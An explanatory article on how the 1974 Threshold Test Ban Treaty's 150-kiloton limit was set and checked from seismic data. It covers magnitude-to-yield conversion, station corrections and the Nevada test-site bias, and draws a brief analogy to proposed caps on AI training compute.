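# Verifying limits on underground nuclear test yields, and what the record implies for limits on AI compute

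## What an underground test yield limit is

An underground test yield limit is a ceiling on the energy that an underground nuclear weapon test may release. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed on 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a limit of 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they would observe it from 31 March 1976. Neither country had instruments near the other's explosions until the late 1980s, so each had to estimate the other's yields from ground motion thousands of kilometres away. Whether these estimates could be accurate enough became a long political dispute.

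Yield is the energy that an explosion releases promptly, measured in kilotons. A kiloton originally meant the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, but the National Academy of Sciences' *CTBT Monitoring Capability* (2002) gives its modern value as a trillion calories, or 4.2 × 10^12 joules. Nearly all the energy emerges in about a microsecond. The radioactive fission fragments go on giving off heat for years, but by convention the yield excludes that heat. It is less clear whether to count the small amount of energy released when the surrounding rock captures neutrons that escape the device, so two careful people could assign slightly different yields to the same explosion.

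### Three treaties

The first treaty limit on nuclear testing restricted where countries could test. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which dates from 5 August 1963 and took effect on 10 October that year, prohibits nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, according to the State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Underground tests of any yield remained legal provided that, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes, no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. Large underground tests sometimes broke that condition. Timerbaev (2007), who negotiated both of the later treaties for the Soviet side, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that Washington and Moscow filed serious claims against each other over such leaks.

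By 1974 the Soviet Union was asking for a ban on all testing, but the two sides disagreed over inspection. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, Lodal told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that the United States insisted on visits to suspicious sites, while the Soviets would accept only monitoring from outside. Banning only large tests avoided this problem. Ifft, who was deputy to the chief US negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that delegations drafted the treaty in Moscow in about five weeks and left the yield limit blank for their leaders to fill in. Article I, as reproduced by FAS, bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976 and requires each side to keep the number of its tests to a minimum. Under a protocol, the two sides would exchange data about their test sites, including the yields of some past explosions,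 once both had ratified the treaty. Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

The 1974 treaty set no binding limit on nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Soviet Union had an active programme of these, 124 in all by Timerbaev's count, for purposes such as storing gas underground and moving earth for canals. A device for digging a canal is essentially the same as a weapon, and no inspector could establish what its owners hoped to learn from firing it. The negotiators therefore classified explosions by location rather than intent. As Ifft explains, any nuclear explosion inside a declared weapon test site counted as a weapon test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as a peaceful one. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, applied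 the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. It allowed group explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, provided that observers on site could confirm that no single charge exceeded 150 kilotons.

Ratification took much longer than negotiation. The Ford administration held the first treaty back until the second was ready because a limit on weapon tests alone would have been incomplete, according to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*. In 1976 each country announced separately that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit in the meantime. President Carter then withdrew both treaties from the Senate to pursue a complete ban, and the Senate later failed twice to approve them. It gave its consent on 25 September 1990, and both treaties entered into force on 11 December 1990 with new protocols that permitted measurement at the test site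 itself. For most of the fourteen years from 1976 to 1990, the two countries kept, or claimed to keep, a numerical limit without exchanging the data that their own experts had thought necessary to check it.

### Why 150 kilotons

Accounts of how the limit was set at 150 kilotons differ. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) write that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons. In their account, President Nixon proposed 100 on arriving in Moscow, and Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on it. Timerbaev gives a second-hand account from a former deputy of Kissinger's, in which the US military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko settled on 200, and Nixon then held out for 150 at the summit.

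Neither story fits the documents of the time well. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, set a floor of 100 kilotons. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, from shortly afterwards but before the summit, he told Nixon that the US position was 150 for the time being. At the same meeting, Schlesinger said that the difference between 75 and 150 was not very great and that a lower threshold might even suit the United States. He may have changed his mind within weeks, on his own or at his department's urging, but the remark fits poorly with the claim that he insisted on 150. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the summit, Kissinger reported that the US side had proposed 150 kilotons, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev accepted the figure in the same session, calling it "a big concession on our part".

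The reasons for a limit in this range are clearer than the sequence of offers. Kissinger argued that a ceiling as high as 500 kilotons would mean almost nothing, because estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two. But a low ceiling would have cut into American weapon development, and Kissinger recommended the treaty to Nixon partly because it would permit a vigorous US test programme and keep the weapon laboratories operating. Large explosions at the Nevada test site also shook buildings in Las Vegas, so the United States could no longer carry out its biggest tests on the mainland, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, where it was thought to have tested up to about 3,000 kilotons. A limit of 150 kilotons removed this Soviet advantage and required the United States to give up little. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that this probably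 decided the limit, rather than verification, since seismic stations abroad could readily monitor a limit of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons. The minutes support their conclusion about the weapon programme, but also show that verification mattered in ruling out very high limits.

The Soviet side first proposed a more elaborate scheme that left tests below about 5 or 10 kilotons unrestricted, banned those above an upper limit, and set a quota for the range between. The Americans refused the quota because a country could set off several devices at once and pass them off as one test. Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet weapon ministry and the military wanted a separate quota for each level of yield: one or two explosions a little above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. That would have needed very strict monitoring, which the Soviet government was not ready to accept either.

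The treaty set its limit in kilotons of yield, though it could have limited the seismic signal itself. The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) suggested a threshold of seismic magnitude 5.8, magnitude being a logarithmic measure of how strongly the ground moves at distant stations. Such a limit is easy to check, but it allows different amounts of energy at sites with different rock. The United States chose yield instead, on condition that the Soviets supplied geological data and confined their tests to named sites. Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that someone would still have to convert the yield into a seismic signal. The instruments used to check the limit recorded only ground motion, and most of the later argument was about this conversion.

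### What the limit restrained

The limit stopped tests of a size that both countries had been conducting. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests with reported yields above 150 kilotons between 1972 and 1976, three of them between 1.5 and 10 megatons. He also counts at least 13 such American tests, although that total includes a very large test from 1971. Tests above 150 kilotons would have been unlawful after March 1976.

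But both countries had almost two years' notice. In his memorandum, Kissinger ordered the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department to plan a programme that would finish all essential testing above 100 kilotons by January 1976, and Schlesinger told Nixon that the commission would concentrate on tests above the threshold. According to van der Vink and Paine, the tests in this period included prototypes of new warheads and bombs, and the American ones had yields roughly two to seven times the coming limit. In 1987 the director of the Lawrence Livermore weapon laboratory testified that these tests had let the United States certify the yields of the MX and Trident II missile warheads and the B83 bomb. He added that the United States normally assumed the Soviets had done the same.

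Smaller tests continued at a steady pace, with about 220 American and 278 Soviet tests in the fourteen years before ratification. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, concluded that the test treaties had not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs. Designers could test at a lower yield and extrapolate, and high yields mattered less as missiles became more accurate. Schlesinger had already told Nixon in 1974 that warhead technology no longer determined how fast weapons developed, and that even a complete halt to testing would not do severe damage.

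Schlesinger and Kissinger disagreed about who would gain from the limit. Schlesinger thought it would let the Soviets catch up in small, efficient warheads, where America led, while barring America from testing at the high yields on which the Soviets had been working. Kissinger replied that it would preserve the American lead in yield for a given weight and keep the Soviets, whose missiles could lift heavier payloads, from using that capacity for bigger explosions. The two arguments rested on different guesses about what Soviet designers could still learn from tests under 150 kilotons, and neither man had much evidence on that.

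### From fireball to seismic wave

*Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) divides an underground explosion into three phases, each of which offers a different way to measure the yield.

In the first, the nuclear charge reaches about ten million degrees within about a microsecond. The charge and the nearest rock turn to vapour and form a bubble of hot gas at hundreds of millions of times atmospheric pressure, which expands and leaves a cavity. The cavity's final radius and the time it takes to form both grow roughly with the cube root of the yield. Formation takes about 90 milliseconds for one kiloton and, by the same rule, about half a second for 150 kilotons.

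The expanding gas drives a shock wave into the surrounding rock, which begins the hydrodynamic phase. At first the shock travels much faster than sound does in undisturbed rock, and its stress so far exceeds the rock's strength that the rock flows like a fluid. The shock weakens as it spreads, and the phase ends when the rock's strength begins to affect its motion again.

After that the wave is still strong enough to break rock. Heavy fracturing extends to about three times the cavity's radius, and fracturing mostly stops beyond about five times that radius. From there the wave is elastic, meaning that the ground moves and then springs back. These seismic waves typically carry less than 5 per cent of the explosion's energy, but instruments on other continents can still record them.

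Radiochemical methods belong to the first phase. Chemists recover debris from the site and compare the amounts of fission fragments and fusion products with the material originally in the device to work out how much of it reacted. Weapon laboratories can do this with their own tests, but Lamb lists three drawbacks for a treaty: the inspecting country must take measurements at the other's test site, it may need to know something about the bomb's design to get a precise answer, and the debris can reveal more about the bomb's design and performance than its owner is willing to share. The third is the most awkward, because better chemistry makes it worse. Treaty negotiators therefore did not usually consider the method.

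Hydrodynamic methods use the second phase. At a given distance, a larger explosion produces a stronger and faster shock, so analysts who know how the surrounding rock behaves under pressure can work out the yield from a sensor placed in it close to the device. This too requires access to the site, but it reveals less about the weapon. Seismic methods use the last phase and can work from outside the country, but their results depend on everything the wave passes through.

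During the 1980s some American officials called the hydrodynamic approach "direct" and seismology indirect. The physicist Lamb rejected the distinction. In all three methods, the explosion produces a signal that travels through a medium to a sensor. The reliability of each method depends on how well analysts understand what happens to the signal on the way, and every method has some errors that shift all its results in the same direction.

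### Detecting, identifying and measuring

Monitoring a test treaty involves separate tasks that public debate often treated as one. Detection means recognising that something has shaken the ground and finding where. Identification means deciding whether the source was a nuclear explosion or something else, such as an earthquake or a mine blast. If the treaty sets a yield threshold, monitors must also estimate the explosion's yield.

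The difficulty of each task depends on the size of the explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismic networks could detect and identify explosions below one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them. Still, the National Academy of Sciences reports that after the Soviet Union broke up, newly opened archives of seismic records from Central Asia revealed 26 explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site in eastern Kazakhstan that more distant stations had missed, most of them below a kiloton. Verifying a ban on all testing depends on catching explosions this small. At 150 kilotons, detection and identification are rarely a problem, because stations all over the world record the explosion and analysts can readily tell what it was. The dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was almost entirely about the remaining task, estimating the yield. A monitor who was certain that a Soviet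 test had taken place could still be unsure whether it had released 120 kilotons or 180.

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Like a yield limit, such a cap would restrict a quantity that outsiders may have to estimate from indirect signs, against the wishes of a party with reasons to keep its methods secret. Two rivals lived under the 150-kiloton limit for years, and the record of errors, accusations and fixes is unusually full.

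## Converting a seismic magnitude into a yield

American analysts in the 1980s estimated yields from seismic records in three steps, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. They calculated a magnitude from the height of the waves recorded at many stations, adjusted it for the geology of the test site, and converted the result into a yield with an equation based on past explosions. For Soviet tests they relied on stations more than 2,000 kilometres away, a range seismologists call teleseismic.

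### The P-wave magnitude

The first wave to arrive is the P wave, which travels through the Earth's interior by squeezing and stretching the rock. Its size gives the body-wave magnitude:

mb = log(A/T) + B

A is the largest swing of the ground in the first few seconds, measured from peak to trough in nanometres (billionths of a metre) after correcting for the instrument's magnification. T is the period, the time in seconds the wave takes to complete one cycle at that point on the record, usually 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for P waves. B is an empirical correction for distance, since the wave's height changes as it travels. The logarithm is to base 10, so a tenfold larger swing adds one unit to the magnitude and a doubling adds 0.3.

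Stations record different magnitudes for the same explosion. According to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), uncorrected readings of a single event vary by one magnitude unit or more, and one unit is a factor of ten in wave height. Irregularities in the Earth focus waves towards some places and scatter them away from others, and the rock beneath a station can amplify them. Averaging over many stations helps if they lie in different directions and at different distances, because focusing near the explosion can make all the stations on a continent read high or low together.

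A station that reads high for one explosion at a test site tends to read high for the others there, so seismologists can average each station's departure from the network mean over a set of well-recorded explosions and subtract that average from the station's later readings. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, derived such station corrections from nine large explosions at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the Soviet Union held the site's largest tests after 1976. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that station corrections cut the standard deviation of a single reading from 0.3–0.4 magnitude units to 0.1–0.15. The National Research Council puts the typical scatter at 0.3 or more even after correction, but it may mean the whole spread of the readings rather than the standard deviation, in which case the two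 figures are not far apart.

Station corrections also keep averages comparable when the network changes. If one station in ten reads 0.4 units high and is out of service for one test, the uncorrected average drops by 0.04 even though the explosion was no smaller. Sykes faced a larger version of this problem because he had data from the many Canadian and French stations for only some explosions. With corrections and 80 to 100 stations for the larger explosions, he aimed to reduce the standard error of the average to between 0.015 and 0.03. Howe, Ekström and Richards (2020), in *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses*, later found that magnitudes from a fixed worldwide network fitted the yields Russia announced in the early 1990s remarkably well. They concluded that the method of assigning magnitudes must stay stable over decades.

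Some readings are missing because of the explosion's size. A weak wave is lost in the background noise at stations that tend to read low, so an average over the remaining stations is too high. A very strong wave can drive an instrument off its scale, which biases the average low. In *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions at the Shagan River*, Ringdal and Marshall (1989) studied 96 explosions at that site using a maximum-likelihood method, which treats a station's failure to detect a wave as information about how small the wave was there.

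### Surface waves, Lg waves and seismic moment

Rayleigh waves arrive after the P wave and travel along the Earth's surface. Analysts measure them where their period is close to 20 seconds:

Ms = log(A/T) + D

A and T mean the same as before, but they come from an instrument that records slow ground motion, and D is the distance correction for Rayleigh waves. The formula resembles the one for mb, but the two scales give different values for the same explosion. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has an mb of about 6.1 but an Ms of only about 4.3, according to the relation Sykes uses for surface waves. Rayleigh waves stay near the surface and so largely avoid the hot rock in the upper mantle that weakens P waves under some test sites. But explosions generate them poorly, and the Office of Technology Assessment warns that distant stations may not detect them from explosions below 50 kilotons.

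The Lg wave is a train of faster vibrations, with periods near one second, that travels through the continental crust at about 3.5 kilometres per second. The seismologist Otto Nuttli introduced a magnitude for it in 1973:

mb(Lg) = 5.0 + log[A(10 km)/110]

A(10 km) is the height the wave would have had 10 kilometres from the explosion. Analysts calculate it by working back from the station, allowing for how the wave spreads and how much energy the rock absorbs along the way. The 110 is the height, in the same unit as A, that corresponds to magnitude 5.0.

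Lg combines energy that leaves the explosion at many angles, which evens out irregularities, so a few stations can give a stable result. Ringdal and Marshall measured it at two arrays (groups of linked sensors), one in Norway and one in West Germany. At the Norwegian array, corrected readings from single sensors typically differed by only about 0.035 magnitude units. But both arrays were more than 4,000 kilometres from the test site and could measure Lg reliably only for explosions above roughly 30 to 40 kilotons. Sykes thought that good stations inside the Soviet Union could use Lg for explosions as small as about one kiloton. Complex crust along the route can also block the wave.

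Seismic moment describes the source rather than the wave. Analysts calculate how strong an outward push at the explosion site would have produced the recorded surface waves. Earlier work that Ringdal and Marshall cite found that the explosion's long-period source strength, from which moment follows, rises in direct proportion to yield, but analysts must know the properties of the surrounding rock to convert it into a yield. The calculation can also separate the explosion itself from natural ground movement that the explosion triggers. But at low yields, analysts cannot derive the moment from distant surface waves because those waves are too weak to detect.

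P waves remain detectable at much lower yields. In 1966 the Soviet Union set off a 1.1-kiloton explosion in salt at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea, and Sykes measured its mb as 4.52 from the records of 16 stations. Before digital recording and closer stations, P waves were often the only usable measure for small explosions.

### Fitting the equation

Latter, Martinelli and Teller (1959), in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions*, started from observations that the height of distant seismic signals was roughly proportional to the energy of the explosion. If one quantity is proportional to another, their logarithms fall on a straight line, and the equation for converting magnitude into yield has that form:

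M = A + B log Y + bias correction

M is any of the magnitudes above, and Y is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants unrelated to the A and B in the formula for mb. Without the bias correction, A is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. B is the slope, the amount by which the magnitude rises when the yield increases tenfold. The bias correction accounts for differences in how well the rock beneath each test site transmits seismic waves.

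Seismologists find A and B by plotting the magnitudes of explosions of known yield against the logarithms of those yields and fitting a line. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1988 that the United States knew the yields of its own tests and of some French ones, but that the Soviet Union had announced very few. The equation for Soviet tests was therefore based on explosions elsewhere. Early versions assumed that explosions in granite would follow the same line at every site. The constants in official use were classified, so researchers outside government could not check them.

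If the height of the P wave were proportional to yield, B would equal 1. Published values of B for mb mostly lie between 0.75 and 0.9, because larger explosions put a larger share of their signal into periods longer than the roughly one second at which analysts read P waves. Measures based on longer periods have slopes closer to 1. Sykes, for example, uses 0.97 for Ms.

Estimating the slope reliably requires explosions of very different yields. In Sykes's fit, two Soviet explosions in salt, of 1.1 and 25 kilotons, had the most influence on the slope, but including or excluding them made little difference to the magnitudes he calculated for 100 to 150 kilotons. An error in the slope therefore matters less for checking a 150-kiloton limit than an error that raises or lowers the whole line.

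Ringdal and Marshall had to use a single explosion to set the constant in their equation relating magnitude to yield. On 15 January 1965, the Soviet Union blasted a crater at Shagan River to make a reservoir. The crater's radius was 204 metres and the charge was buried 200 metres deep. Under Soviet rules relating such dimensions to yield, each figure implied 111 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall estimated that a fully buried explosion of that size would have had an Lg magnitude of 5.96. They assumed a slope of 0.9, based on earlier comparisons between measures, and solved for the constant: 5.96 − 0.9 × log 111 = 4.12. Because all their other yields depend on this constant, if the 1965 yield was really 10 per cent higher than they assumed, the others should be 10 per cent higher too.

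Sykes instead used explosions of announced yield in several parts of the world, adjusting their magnitudes to the values he would have expected at Shagan River. Sykes and Cifuentes (1984), in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, had earlier calculated yields from Ms for some Soviet tests and used them to set the line relating mb to yield. Sykes reports that his 1991 yields agree with Ringdal and Marshall's to within about 15 per cent, which is reassuring because the two calibrations rest on largely different explosions.

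### A worked example

An often-quoted relation for Semipalatinsk is mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) gives it as a summary of much earlier work and credits it to a 1992 paper by Ringdal and colleagues. For an explosion exactly at the treaty limit of 150 kilotons, log Y is 2.176, so the magnitude is 4.45 + (0.75 × 2.176) = 6.08.

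A monitor has the magnitude and wants the yield, so the equation has to run backwards:

Y = 10^((mb − 4.45)/0.75)

A magnitude of 6.08 corresponds to a yield of about 150 kilotons. If the measurement is 0.1 too high, at 6.18, the estimate rises to about 203 kilotons, and if it is 0.1 too low, the estimate falls to about 110. An error of 0.1 in magnitude multiplies or divides the estimated yield by 10^(0.1/0.75), or 1.36. An uncorrected reading from one station has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3.4 in yield. Station corrections reduce the factor to about 1.4 to 1.6, and averaging over many stations reduces it further.

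Other published relations for the same site give slightly different answers.

| Source and area | P-wave relation | mb at 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Khalturin and colleagues, Semipalatinsk | 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 6.08 |
| National Research Council, citing Adushkin, Semipalatinsk | 4.45 + 0.77 log Y | 6.13 |
| Sykes, southwestern Shagan River | 4.48 + 0.79 log Y | 6.20 |
| Ringdal and Marshall, southwestern Shagan River | 4.17 + 0.90 log Y | 6.13 |
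| Ringdal and Marshall, northeastern Shagan River | 4.02 + 0.90 log Y | 5.98 |

Part of the difference comes from the magnitudes. Sykes recomputed his with station corrections, while Adushkin's relation uses magnitudes without them. Putting a magnitude from one catalogue into an equation based on another can introduce an error unrelated to the explosion itself. The difference between 6.08 and 6.20 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in yield.

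In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of two 1972 tests, which can be used to check the conversion. They gave 165 kilotons for the test of 2 November and 140 for that of 10 December. Ringdal and Marshall list body-wave magnitudes of 6.16 and 5.96, which the relation for the whole site converts to about 191 and 103 kilotons. The relation therefore overstates the first yield by 15 per cent and understates the second by 26 per cent.

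The first explosion was in the southwest of the Shagan River area and the second in the northeast. Ringdal and Marshall had compared P waves with Lg waves across the area and found a difference of about 0.15 magnitude units between its two ends. They thought the most likely cause was focusing of the P waves in the mantle below, though they could not exclude some variation in Lg. With their separate constants for the two ends, the estimates become 163 and 143 kilotons, very close to the published figures, which Ringdal and Marshall had not used to set the constants. Two explosions are a small sample, but Ringdal (1989) soon compared four published yields with both kinds of magnitude and again found far more scatter in mb than in Lg.

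### Why equal yields can give unequal signals

The share of an explosion's energy that becomes seismic waves, which seismologists call coupling, depends on the surrounding material. Dry, porous rock couples poorly because crushing the empty pores absorbs energy from the shock. Water-filled pores resist crushing, so explosions in similar rock below the water table produce stronger waves. According to the National Research Council, an explosion in clay or in a water-filled cavity can have an mb 0.5 units higher than one in ordinary hard rock, while one in dry porous rock should have an mb 0.5 units lower.

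With the relation for Semipalatinsk, a magnitude half a unit too low would make a 150-kiloton explosion in dry porous rock look like one of about 32 kilotons in hard rock. Sykes therefore based his equation only on explosions in hard rock or below the water table. He found that the Azgir explosions in salt coupled about as well as those in hard rock at Shagan River and in Nevada granite.

The way an explosion is set off also affects its magnitude. Khalturin and colleagues compared hundreds of chemical explosions with the strongest signal that a charge of the same size could produce in hard rock. Typical mining and construction blasts fell short by 1.5 to 2 magnitude units. These blasts usually consist of many charges fired in sequence, often at shallow depth, whereas a nuclear test releases its energy at one point almost instantly. A magnitude-yield relation for nuclear tests can therefore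 mislead when applied to other kinds of explosions.

An explosion's depth affects the recorded P wave because some of the wave travels up, reflects off the ground surface and arrives soon enough after the direct wave to overlap with it. For a fully buried explosion, the largest swing on the record includes this echo. The 1965 crater explosion broke through the surface, which changed the echo and probably made the measured magnitude too low. To estimate by how much, Ringdal and Marshall compared the largest swing with the first swing, which arrives before the echo. The logarithm of the ratio of the largest swing to the first averaged 0.75 for buried explosions and was 0.62 for the crater explosion. They added the difference, 0.13, to the measured magnitude of 5.87 and used 6.00. With their slope of 0.9, leaving out this correction would have changed the yield by a factor of about 1.4.

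An explosion can also release stress that geological processes have built up in the surrounding rock, an effect seismologists call tectonic release. It acts like a small earthquake at the same place and time, so its surface waves mix with those of the explosion and distort Ms. Seismologists can detect tectonic release from Love waves, a second type of surface wave that shakes the ground from side to side. A perfectly symmetrical explosion would not generate Love waves, so strong ones indicate that the rock has slipped.

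Sykes corrected Ms by comparing the heights of the Love and Rayleigh waves. Where the ratio of Love to Rayleigh was below 0.6, he adjusted the magnitude upwards in proportion, because the type of slip at Shagan River tended to weaken the Rayleigh waves. Where the ratio was higher, he judged that the correction required a full calculation of the forces at the source. Even after correction, his yields from Ms scattered much more than those from P or Lg waves, and he left them out of his averages.

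Tectonic release explains only part of the trouble with surface waves. In *Vertical force scaling in seismic source models of underground nuclear explosions* (2020), Howe and colleagues studied 71 explosions at Shagan River between 1977 and 1989. Their model allowed each explosion to push harder vertically than sideways, and they calculated how unequal the forces had to be to reconcile its P waves with its surface waves. Explosions that were shallow for their size typically needed a stronger vertical force, while deeper ones came closer to pushing equally in all directions. Two tests of the same yield at different depths could therefore have different Ms values even without tectonic release.

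These local effects make it risky to apply one site's surface-wave relation to another. For example, a relation from Nevada gives yields for North Korean tests that are roughly twice the P-wave estimates (Patton and Randall, 2014). Analysts generally preferred mb because released stress disturbs it less and P waves from small explosions carry further. But P waves, unlike surface waves, pass through the upper mantle beneath the test site, where differences in temperature can make explosions of the same yield look very different.

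## Why equal explosions look different at different test sites

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union each set off a 150-kiloton explosion in similar rock, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. Distant stations would record P waves with about twice the amplitude from the Soviet explosion. Seismologists call the resulting difference in magnitude the test-site bias. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at about 0.3 to 0.4 units of mb. Analysts who estimated Soviet yields from American test experience first had to subtract this bias from the Soviet magnitudes, and for more than a decade American officials and scientists disagreed about how much to subtract.

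### Hot rock under Nevada

The P waves that reach distant stations travel steeply down from an explosion through the crust and upper mantle. The crust under Nevada is stretching, and the mantle below it is unusually hot. Hot rock does not spring back perfectly when a wave squeezes it, so some of the wave's energy turns into heat with each cycle. The mantle beneath Semipalatinsk is cooler, so P waves lose much less energy passing through it.

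Averaging over many stations cannot remove this difference. Almost every seismic path out of Nevada begins in the hot zone, so stations in all directions record low magnitudes.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, seismologists think that hot mantle also lies beneath the French test sites in Algeria and the Pacific, but not beneath the Soviet Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya or the American sites in Mississippi and on Amchitka Island, Alaska. The Algerian site matters because the original American equation relied on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. If hot mantle had reduced the P-wave height of both groups of explosions, the agreement between them could not have shown that a cold site would behave differently.

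The American test LONGSHOT, fired on Amchitka in 1965, was a warning that the Nevada formula could overstate a yield almost fourfold. Its announced yield was 80 kilotons, but Van der Vink and Paine report that the formula converted its magnitude into 300 kilotons. With a slope of 0.75, that error corresponds to about 0.43 magnitude units. Amchitka lies above a subduction zone, where ocean floor sinks into the mantle, so nobody could simply apply that offset to Kazakhstan.

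### What the bias does to a yield estimate

The relation mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y describes Semipalatinsk. If the bias is 0.35 and the slope is the same at both sites, equal explosions in Nevada follow mb = 4.10 + 0.75 log Y. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada equation gets

Y = 10^((6.08 − 4.10)/0.75) ≈ 440 kilotons

The estimate is too high by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9, whatever the size of the explosion. With a slope of 0.9 instead of 0.75, the factor would be about 2.4.

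Subtracting only part of the bias leaves some of the error, and subtracting too much creates an error in the other direction. The table gives the estimated yield for a test of exactly 150 kilotons, again assuming a slope of 0.75.

| Correction subtracted from mb | Estimate if the true bias is 0.35 | Estimate if the true bias is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 440 kt | 600 kt |
| 0.20 | 240 kt | 320 kt |
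| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

A correction that is too small makes lawful tests look like violations, while one that is too large can hide violations. For example, if the true bias is 0.35 and the analyst subtracts 0.45, a test of about 200 kilotons appears to be at the limit. Officials who chose a correction were therefore also choosing which error they would rather risk.

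More Soviet tests would not have settled the matter. *Testing the hypothesis of TTBT (Threshold Test Ban Treaty) compliance*, a report by the contractor Teledyne Geotech on work from 1982 to 1984, pointed out that analysts used the same bias value for every explosion at a site, so the errors in their estimates were correlated. If the errors were independent, ten tests that all appeared to be 20 per cent over the limit would be strong evidence of cheating, but a single mistake in the bias could produce all ten results. The report proposed checking whether the whole set of magnitudes was compatible with yields that were all below 150 kilotons.

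The correction also affected American estimates of the whole Soviet weapon programme. In *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) calculated that Soviet underground tests had released a total of 59 megatons if there was no bias, but 19 megatons with the bias values they considered correct. Jack Evernden was a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, and Gerald Marsh was a defence analyst at Argonne National Laboratory. Both openly criticised the official correction, and Evernden had done some of the early research on the bias.

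### Comparing P waves with surface waves

Because Rayleigh waves largely avoid the hot mantle, seismologists can match explosions at two sites by Ms and then compare their mb. In 1972 the seismologists P. D. Marshall and P. W. Basham published both magnitudes for explosions in Eurasia and North America. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces the comparison, in which the North American explosions have lower mb values than Eurasian ones with the same Ms. Evernden and John Filson had published evidence of the same difference in 1971.

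Evernden and Marsh later made the comparison for 33 Soviet explosions, using magnitudes from Sykes and Cifuentes. The yields they calculated from mb with the Nevada equation were three to four times those they calculated from Ms. They then tried several values of the bias to see which made the two sets of yields agree. A value of 0.2 was clearly too small. About 0.35 fit the explosions at Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 fit those at Semipalatinsk better.

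This comparison shows that the two magnitudes disagree, but not which one is wrong. If tectonic release weakened the Rayleigh waves from Semipalatinsk, as Sykes found it tended to do at Shagan River, Ms would be too low and the bias would seem larger than it was. Evernden and Marsh replied that seismologists now generally saw no evidence of a serious effect on the large explosions after 1976. They conceded that where the release was strong, analysts might be unable to determine the proper Ms to within 0.1. Lg waves provide a partial check, because comparing mb with Lg magnitudes also gives an offset of about 0.3 to 0.4 and does not use Rayleigh waves.

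### Evidence from the mantle itself

Seismologists have also tested this explanation with other measurements that can reveal hot rock. Shear waves, or S waves, shake the rock from side to side, and their height is very sensitive to temperature. Comparisons of short-period S waves from Nevada and elsewhere showed the heavy losses that hot mantle should cause. P and S waves also travel more slowly through hot rock. According to Evernden and Marsh, P waves that run along the top of the mantle move at about 7.9 kilometres per second under Nevada and 8.2 to 8.3 under the Soviet sites. The corresponding S waves do not appear under most of the western United States.

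More heat flows out of the ground in the western United States than in most places, and measurements of the rock's electrical conductivity also point to high temperatures below. Because this evidence does not come from seismic waves, it is hard to argue that the bias is only a fault in the magnitude scales. But it cannot be used to calculate how many tenths of a unit to subtract from an mb. Even the difference in P-wave speed, which does relate to wave height, supports a bias of a few tenths but does not determine it to within 0.1 or 0.2.

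Two methods gave more definite values. One used the frequencies in the waves. A fast vibration goes through more cycles than a slow one on the same path, so hot rock removes more of it. If seismologists know the mixture of frequencies an explosion produces, they can compare it with the mixture at a distant station and calculate how much the rock absorbed. Evernden and Marsh report that this method gave a bias of 0.35 for Semipalatinsk. They thought this value could be wrong by as much as 0.1, because the method requires assumptions about the original mixture and because scattering can look like absorption.

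The other method used arrival times. A P wave that has crossed hot rock arrives late as well as weak, and at stations in many regions the delay is closely related to the loss of height. Soviet bulletins had published arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk for decades, and Evernden used them to calculate a bias of 0.45, with a stated error of only 0.02. The full uncertainty is probably larger, because the method assumes that the relationship between delay and height also holds in Kazakhstan, and P-wave magnitudes differ by about 0.15 between the two ends of Shagan River alone. The method could not be used for Novaya Zemlya because no Soviet station was close enough.

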